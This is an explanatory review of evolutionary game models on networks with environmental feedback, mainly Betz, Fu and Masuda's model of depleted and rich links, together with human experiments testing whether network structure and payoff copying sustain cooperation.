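*Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) models environments that belong to a single pair of players. Two business partners, for example, can ruin their own relationship without harming anyone else's, whereas the state of a shared pasture or lake affects everyone who uses it. In the model, each link between two players is either depleted or rich, and its current state determines which payoff table they use. The depleted table comes from Weitz and colleagues' model. The rich table has R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, so defection gives a higher payoff there.

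At every step, one of two things happens. With probability ω, the program picks a random player and gives each of that player's links a chance to change state. Otherwise, a random player compares its average payoff with that of a random neighbour and copies the neighbour with a probability given by the S-shaped curve. The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying, and Betz and colleagues use values far above the range of weak selection. In the simulations, links change state with these probabilities:

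| Link between | Depleted to rich | Rich to depleted | Long-run share of time rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 0.4 | 0.5 | 44% |
| Two defectors | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |

The percentages follow from the two probabilities if the players keep their strategies, and they help to explain what happens on a complete network. When links change much faster than strategies, each player effectively earns the long-run average payoff on every type of link. These averages are R = 3.55, S = 0.56, T = 3.44 and P = 0.60. Although a rich link rewards defection, the averaged payoffs form a coordination game, which rewards players for matching each other. Cooperators win if they start as more than about 31% of the players, and defectors win otherwise.

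Slowly changing links have the opposite effect, because they still reflect how earlier players behaved. A lone cooperator among defectors inherits depleted links, which favour cooperation, while a lone defector among cooperators inherits rich links, which favour defection. At ω = 0.05, the equations of Betz and colleagues give the lone cooperator about 0.68 per link, compared with 0.60 for the defectors around it. The lone defector earns about 3.69, compared with 3.55 for the cooperators. Because a lone player of either type earns more than its neighbours, neither uniform population is stable, and the equations predict cycles.

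### What the simulations found

Betz and colleagues ran the model on four networks: a complete network of 1,000 players, and three sparser ones of 10,000 players each. These were a random network with ten neighbours per player, a random network with four, and a square grid, also with four. Here is what happened as the speed of the links and the strength of selection varied:

| ω and β | Complete network | Ten neighbours | Four neighbours |
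|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 5 | Full defection or full cooperation, depending on the start | Cooperation rises from every start | Intermediate cooperation |
| 0.05 and 5 | One strategy takes over within one cycle | Swings die down | Swings die down, about 57% cooperate |
| 0.15 and 4 | Lasting swings | Swings die down | Swings die down |
| 0.2 and 2.6, or 0.3 and 5 | Settles at a mixture | Settles at a mixture with fewer cooperators | Settles at a mixture with fewer cooperators |

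The upper row shows how the initial share of cooperators affects the outcome when links change quickly. On the complete network, populations that began with 20% cooperators or fewer ended in full defection, and those that began with 40% or more ended in full cooperation. At 30%, close to the calculated threshold of 31%, the outcome varied from run to run. When each player had ten neighbours, cooperation grew even if only 1% of players cooperated at first.

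Whether a sparse network helps therefore depends on the initial share of cooperators. When that share is 20% or less, both sparse random networks improve the outcome, since the population would otherwise end in full defection. When it is 40% or more, having only four neighbours reduces cooperation, because the population stops at an intermediate level when it could have reached full cooperation. Ten neighbours seem to be a better compromise at these settings, preventing full defection in populations that start with few cooperators while limiting cooperation less in the others.

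Betz and colleagues do not isolate why bistability (the existence of two stable outcomes) disappears, but one clue is that the coordination game is weak. The payoff for cooperating with a cooperator is only 0.10 higher than for defecting against one, and the payoff for defecting against a defector is only 0.04 higher than for cooperating with one. A modest benefit from having similar neighbours, or a modest advantage for newcomers, could be enough to change the type of game.

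For the other settings, every simulation began with half the players cooperating. At ω = 0.05, everyone in the complete network ended up using the same strategy. A steady 57% is much better than that outcome if nobody cooperates, and much worse if everybody does. The equations for a complete network instead predict an endless cycle, but it passes so close to 0% and 100% that random variation eliminates one strategy in a population of 1,000. According to Betz and colleagues, *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) had already found that one strategy can take over in simulations of Weitz and colleagues' original model.

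At ω = 0.3, sparse networks are worse for cooperation. On a complete network, the equations settle at about 92% cooperators. All three sparser networks ended with a smaller share of cooperators from the same start, and there were no damaging cycles that sparseness might have prevented.

Sparse networks also kept populations away from the extremes in the resource game, but probably largely by slowing their approach to those extremes. In the model with changing links, pair approximation predicts that the intermediate level on networks with four neighbours is stable, so it would persist over time.

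The pair approximation was fairly accurate on the random networks, with one exception. With ten neighbours and ω = 0.05, it predicted swings that grow until they reach a fixed size, but the simulated swings died down. It was less accurate on the grid, which has many short loops, than on the random network with four neighbours.

A steady average can also hide local cycles. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback in a network with two communities* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2024), modelled two communities, each with its own environment, and a third environment for meetings between them. The communities could cycle in opposition, with cooperation rising in one while it fell in the other, and such swings partly cancel out in the population's average. On a grid of 10,000 players, maps of individual neighbourhoods would show whether the neighbourhoods had settled as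 well as the average.

### Why the studies disagree

The models differ in several ways at once, so their results do not test a single claim about having few neighbours:

| Model | Environment | Copying rule | Rich environment rewards | Fewer neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella and colleagues | One for all | Death-birth | Defection | Damp swings if T − R exceeds P − S |
| Wang and colleagues | One for all | Birth-death | Defection | Leave swings undamped |
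| Wang and colleagues | One for all | Birth-death | Cooperation | Help or harm, depending on θ and on the speed of copying |
| Betz and colleagues (2026) | One per link | Pairwise comparison, strong selection | Defection | Damp swings and remove bistability |

In two of these models with the same environment and payoff table, death-birth copying damps the swings but birth-death copying does not, so the difference must come from the copying rule. Under weak selection, pairwise comparison has the same added term as birth-death copying, so it should not damp the swings either when there is one shared environment. Betz and colleagues did find damping under pairwise comparison, but their model had separate link environments, strong selection and a different rule for environmental change. At least one of these differences must be responsible, but they did not vary them one at a time.

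Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of feedbacks on evolutionary game dynamics in structured populations*, compared the copying rules on a lattice. Under birth-death and imitation, the number of neighbours affected cooperation only when the system ended at a boundary equilibrium. Under death-birth copying, it had no effect. This fits the equations above, in which θ alone fixes the share of cooperators if the environment settles between rich and depleted, as in Stella and colleagues' example. If the environment ends fully rich or fully depleted, it no longer constrains that share, and the number of neighbours can affect cooperation, as in the snowdrift mixture with 62.5% or 87.5% cooperators. Huang and colleagues also found that lattices helped maintain cooperation compared with populations without a network.

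Whether the speed of environmental change can end cycles depends on the model. In Weitz and colleagues' equations, changing this speed, ε, alters the shape of the cycles but cannot end them. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* attributes this to an environment that moves only in response to players' strategies, towards one extreme or the other. When the environment also has its own dynamics, such as a resource that regrows, the relative speed can decide whether cycles occur. The links in Betz and colleagues' model resemble this second kind of environment. Even a link between two cooperators sometimes becomes depleted, so the environment never gets stuck at an extreme, and fast enough updating ends the cycles.

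*Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) uses a third arrangement, between one shared environment and one per link. Every position on a square grid has its own resource, which nearby players use and which cannot spread. There too, a steady state replaced the cycles once the resources changed fast enough. Betz and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that models with a separate environment for each player or neighbourhood often produce more cooperation, though not always. Local environments can also produce waves of cooperation that travel through space.

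The best way to learn how much the location of the environment matters is to change it while keeping everything else the same, as Zhong, Ding and Chen (2026) did in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with local and global environmental feedbacks on spatially embedded networks*. According to Betz and colleagues' summary, the result shows that the average degree and differences in degree can both alter how strategies and the environment develop. None of the three network models in the table covers a ring or a tree. The formulas for regular networks require at least three neighbours, and the sparsest simulations used four.

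### Games that improve when both players cooperate

In a stochastic game, players move between games, and their actions affect which one comes next. *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* contrasts these games with models whose environment changes continuously. The links in Betz and colleagues' model also jump between two states. However, most work on stochastic games assumes that mutual cooperation leads to a game where cooperation is worth more, so the feedback favours cooperators.

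In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, if two players both cooperate, their next donation game has benefit b₁. If either defects, the next game has a smaller benefit b₂. When strategies change slowly, this is almost the same as a single game with R = b₁ − c, S = −c, T = b₂ and P = 0, where c is the cost of cooperating. The temptation to defect is weaker because exploiting a cooperator reduces the benefit available in the next game.

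Cooperation can then succeed even under pairwise comparison, which never favours it in an ordinary donation game. On a large regular network with weak selection, cooperation is favoured when b₁ − b₂ > 2c. This condition does not depend on the number of neighbours, and comparing payoffs in an evenly split population without a network gives the same result. Cooperation therefore succeeds here because the game changes, not because of the network.

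Under death-birth copying, the two effects combine. For two large stars joined at their hubs, the benefit needed in the better game falls from 2.5 to 1.92 times the cost if b₂ is lower than b₁ by c. In the snowdrift game, a similar change raises the threshold from 0.89 to 1.07, because a driver who shovels alone also receives the smaller benefit, and cooperators mostly meet defectors while they are still rare. The paper finds the same contrast on networks of real contacts, including grooming primates and the members of a karate club.

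### Should players know the state of the environment?

Players in these models usually cooperate with everyone or with no one. They respond to the environment only indirectly, by copying neighbours who earn more. *Network reciprocity reshaped by environmental knowledge and feedback* (2026) compares such players with others who can see the current state and act on it. Under weak selection, knowing the state sometimes raised the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation, an effect the paper calls a "knowledge curse". Whether it occurs depends on how actions change the environment.

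Knowing whether a link is rich or depleted could leave players worse off. Betz and colleagues' players lack this knowledge, but their payoffs can illustrate the effect. An informed player could cooperate on depleted links and defect on rich ones, which is the better action in each case. Against someone who always cooperates, this player earns about 4.38 per round on average, while the partner earns 1.92. The informed strategy should therefore spread among unconditional cooperators. But two informed players keep switching between cooperating on a depleted link and defecting on a rich one, and each earns only 3.40, compared with 3.55 if both always cooperated.

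## Do people copy their neighbours, and does the network change what they do?

The models so far mostly assume that players copy more successful neighbours, but people in experiments do this only some of the time. They often switch strategy for no visible reason, and in several experiments they seemed to respond to what their neighbours did rather than to what those neighbours earned. Most experiments have found that the network makes little difference, but in one, people on fixed rings kept cooperating when the benefits were large enough.

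### Twenty people and one resource

Tu and colleagues had people play their resource game online in groups of twenty, with the same growth and harvest rates as in the simulations. At each step, players chose between the low and the high harvest rate. They could see the stock, their own payoff, and one neighbour's choice and payoff. In some games they could also see the share of their neighbours who cooperated. They did not know how long a game would last.

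In the first ten games, each player's reward depended on that player's own harvest. In the next ten, two groups competed. Only members of the group with the larger total harvest received money, and they shared it in proportion to what each had taken. Cooperation settled at roughly these levels:

| | Yunnan University, China | University of California, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 20% | 40% |
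| Group rewards | 80% | 60% |

By the formula for a constant share of cooperators, the stock would run out with 20% cooperators and settle at 0.06 with 40%, 0.14 with 60% and 0.22 with 80%.

In China, Tu and colleagues used a complete network, and scale-free and small-world networks with a connectivity of 0.2, or about four neighbours per player. All three experiments at Berkeley used complete networks. The network had no significant effect on players' decisions, but none of these experiments tested a ring or a tree.

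This is weak evidence that networks don't matter. Each experiment had only two groups, which played all the games, so the repeated games were not independent tests. The expected effect was also small. In the earlier estimate for a large population, having four neighbours raised cooperation from 15% to 19%. Experiments with two groups per network could easily miss such a difference, even if people copied exactly as the model assumes.

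The effect of group rewards was much larger and appeared at both universities. Participants always played with individual rewards first, so practice could explain part of the difference. However, cooperation usually falls as people gain experience within a game, which makes that explanation less likely.

The games with group rewards also give reason to doubt that people copy higher earners. Cooperation rose above its starting level of one half, although a defector earned more than a cooperator at any given moment. If people had copied higher earners, cooperation would have fallen. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* reports that players tended to adjust their harvests as the resource declined. They could do this without looking at their neighbours, because everyone saw the same stock.

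Tu and colleagues report that their model fits the data well, but they fitted it to the group's overall share of cooperators and chose the time at which players stopped changing strategy separately for each experiment. Such a fit cannot show whether any individual copied a neighbour.

### Rings on which cooperation lasted

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the rule that cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c above the number of neighbours k. They placed people on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side, so everyone had two, four or six neighbours. In each round, a cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points. Everyone then saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

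In a laboratory experiment by Rand and colleagues, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. In some groups players kept their positions, while in others they got new random positions every round. Cooperation started at about 80% in both conditions. The study's regression implies that, in a group of average size, cooperation in the second half of the game was about 76% with fixed positions and 58% with changing ones.

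They then recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds, with about 24 players per group. These games covered all nine combinations of k and b/c. Three combinations met the rule, and Rand and colleagues also ran those three with changing positions. Their regressions imply these levels of cooperation for a group of 24:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring, b/c above k | 65% | 53% |
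| Fixed ring, b/c equal to or below k | 61% | 36% |
| Changing positions, b/c above k | 61% | 42% |

When b/c was above k on a fixed ring, cooperation fell at first and then held steady. Cooperators also formed clusters. The share of neighbours who cooperated was 14 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. No such clusters formed on the other fixed rings.

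The combinations that meet the rule have larger benefits on average, which could encourage cooperation on any network. When Rand and colleagues controlled for the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), the difference in the last round remained but was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Changing positions breaks up clusters, but it also stops people from returning a favour or punishing a defector in the next round. Rand and colleagues point out that cooperation declined on the other fixed rings, even though everyone there also kept the same neighbours. But returning favours is more worthwhile when the benefit is large, so reciprocity might produce a similar pattern.

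Rand and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could hold even without copying. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c is above k. People who keep cooperating as long as they don't lose money would therefore show the same threshold.

### Fixed networks that did not help

Other experiments found no such benefit. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 German students play 25 rounds in groups of 16. The players sat on a virtual four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In some groups players kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the others they got new ones every round. Cooperation began at about 70% in both kinds of group and then declined, with no significant difference between them.

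In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) used a larger grid with eight neighbours per player. According to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, the players were 169 students in Madrid. They earned 7 cents from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 cents when they defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing when the neighbour defected.

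Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments failed because their benefits were too small for the number of neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested this in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, using four-by-four grids with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5, which is greater than the number of neighbours each player had (four). Cooperation still fell from 50% to about 30% within ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

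Grujić and Lenaerts take this as evidence against the rule, but the rule assumes a large population. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact formula from an earlier section gives a threshold of 7, so their benefit was also too small.

The best counterexample comes from a much larger group. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. They placed 625 students on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a scale-free network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were in the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along nearly identical curves.

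The table compares the benefits in these experiments with the exact thresholds for their group sizes. For games other than donation games, the table gives the equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues calculate.

| Experiment | Players per group | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Threshold | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Stayed high |
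| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable, in results that also include rings with two neighbours |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Fell |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Low |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Fell to about 30% |

Every row except the last fits the rule. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran only one group on each network, and that high-school students may experiment more than older players. Both concerns are reasonable, but a single grid of 625 people still has plenty of room for clusters to form.

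The scale-free result has another explanation. Players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link so that they couldn't guess how many links a neighbour had, but this also hid the large totals that hubs earn. In simulations, scale-free networks lose most of their advantage when payoffs are averaged this way, so the experiment could not show whether people would copy a hub whose high total they could see.

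### The same number of neighbours in different arrangements

The b/c > k rule concerns the number of neighbours. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) gave every player five neighbours and varied how those neighbours were linked to each other. Their 24 players contributed to group funds on five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network in which a player's neighbours were rarely linked. Over 23 games of ten rounds, contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks.

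To find out why, Suri and Watts secretly let a computer play four positions. The people linked to those positions gave more when the computer always contributed everything and less when it contributed nothing. Players therefore responded to their neighbours, but tight groups strengthened both the increases and the decreases, so average contributions did not rise.

Generous behaviour did not spread far either. People two steps away from the generous players controlled by the computer gave no more than usual. People linked to two generous players gave less than people linked to one, perhaps because they saw a chance to benefit without contributing.

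Suri and Watts also re-examine a 2007 experiment by Cassar, one of the few to include a ring-like network. Groups of 18 played the prisoner's dilemma on a ring with four neighbours each, on a small-world network and on a random network. Cassar reported less cooperation on the small-world network. According to Suri and Watts, about the same gap was already present in the first 20 of the 80 rounds, so it probably reflects who happened to be in each group. With only three groups per network, chance differences between groups matter a lot.

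Players in this experiment saw their neighbours' contributions but not their neighbours' earnings. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people respond to each other's behaviour, but it cannot test the models in which people copy higher earners.

### Do people copy whoever earns more?

Traulsen and colleagues looked at each of the 5,760 decisions in their groups with fixed neighbours. At the start, 62% of choices matched what a player would do by copying the most successful person nearby. This overstates how much people copied, because with only two strategies a random choice would match half the time. In Traulsen and colleagues' model, which allows for this, players choose at random about 76% of the time in the first round and about 30% in the last.

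Some players clearly weren't copying when they switched. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated defected 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time. Such switches break up clusters. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, on rings that met the rule, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected only 5% of the time.

Rand and colleagues give a formula for how random switching raises the threshold for cooperation. With four neighbours in a large population, the threshold rises from 4 to about 5 if players switch 5% of the time, and to about 10 if they switch 25% of the time. In a group of 24, it is 5.5 even without switching. Random switching and small group size together may raise the threshold above the ratio of 6 that they used, so their four-neighbour ring fits the theory less well than the table suggests.

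Players in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment seemed to respond to payoffs. They were more likely to switch strategies the more their best-paid neighbour with the other strategy had earned. But both cooperators and defectors usually saw defectors earning more, so a general preference for defection would look much like copying by payoff.

Grujić and colleagues proposed a different description, "moody conditional cooperation". People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours also cooperated, while people who have just defected mostly keep defecting whatever their neighbours do. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks. Players who had just defected were, if anything, slightly less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. The payoff differences that players saw did not help predict their next choice.

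The most direct way to separate these explanations is to hide the payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts did this for 64 people, while another 80 could see what their neighbours had earned. Players who could see payoffs were more likely to switch to the strategy of a more successful neighbour, especially when that neighbour had earned much more. This suggests that people don't respond only to their neighbours' actions.

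Seeing payoffs did not make players cooperate more. The paper's regression estimates that, midway through the game, players cooperated about 33% of the time when payoffs were visible and 40% when they were not. The regression treats every decision as independent, but players in a group influence each other, so this difference is less certain than it appears. How often each person cooperated did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

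People therefore probably use both kinds of information. Copying by payoff may be too weak to detect without a comparison group that cannot see payoffs, which could explain why Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no trace of it.

### Why moody cooperation would make the network irrelevant

If players ignore payoffs, a cluster of cooperators loses most of its advantage. Its members still earn more, but their higher earnings don't lead others to join them.

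A simple example shows how little the network then matters. Suppose that players who have just cooperated do so again with probability 0.4 + 0.3f, where f is the share of their neighbours who cooperated. Players who have just defected switch to cooperation with probability 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative. If neighbours are no more alike than strangers, the share of cooperators x settles where

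x = x(0.4 + 0.3x) + 0.2(1 − x),

which gives 28%. The number of neighbours does not appear in the equation, because players respond to the share of neighbours who cooperate. A hub with 16 neighbours therefore cooperates as often on average as a player with two.

Clusters could still raise cooperation slightly, because cooperators inside them see more cooperation. But cooperation would rise only from 28% to 29%, even if the share of neighbours who cooperate were 14 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors, as it was in the successful ring networks of Rand and colleagues.

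Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had predicted such a result in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). They modelled a mixture of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a population with no network. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* similarly reports that when players judge their success without looking at what others earn, the same strategy succeeds on many different networks.

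Networks can affect cooperation in another way if people choose their own neighbours. In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, players who could often change their links dropped defectors and connected to cooperators, which kept cooperation high. Cooperation declined when players could change links only rarely.

In the resource game, a ring could change the outcome only by slowing the spread of the more successful strategy, which requires people to learn mainly from their neighbours. If they respond mostly to the stock, which everyone can see, a ring should make little difference. An experiment could test this by putting some groups on a ring and others on a complete network, and showing the stock to half the groups of each kind. If people copy as the model assumes, the ring should slow the decline in cooperation most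 clearly in the groups that cannot see the stock.
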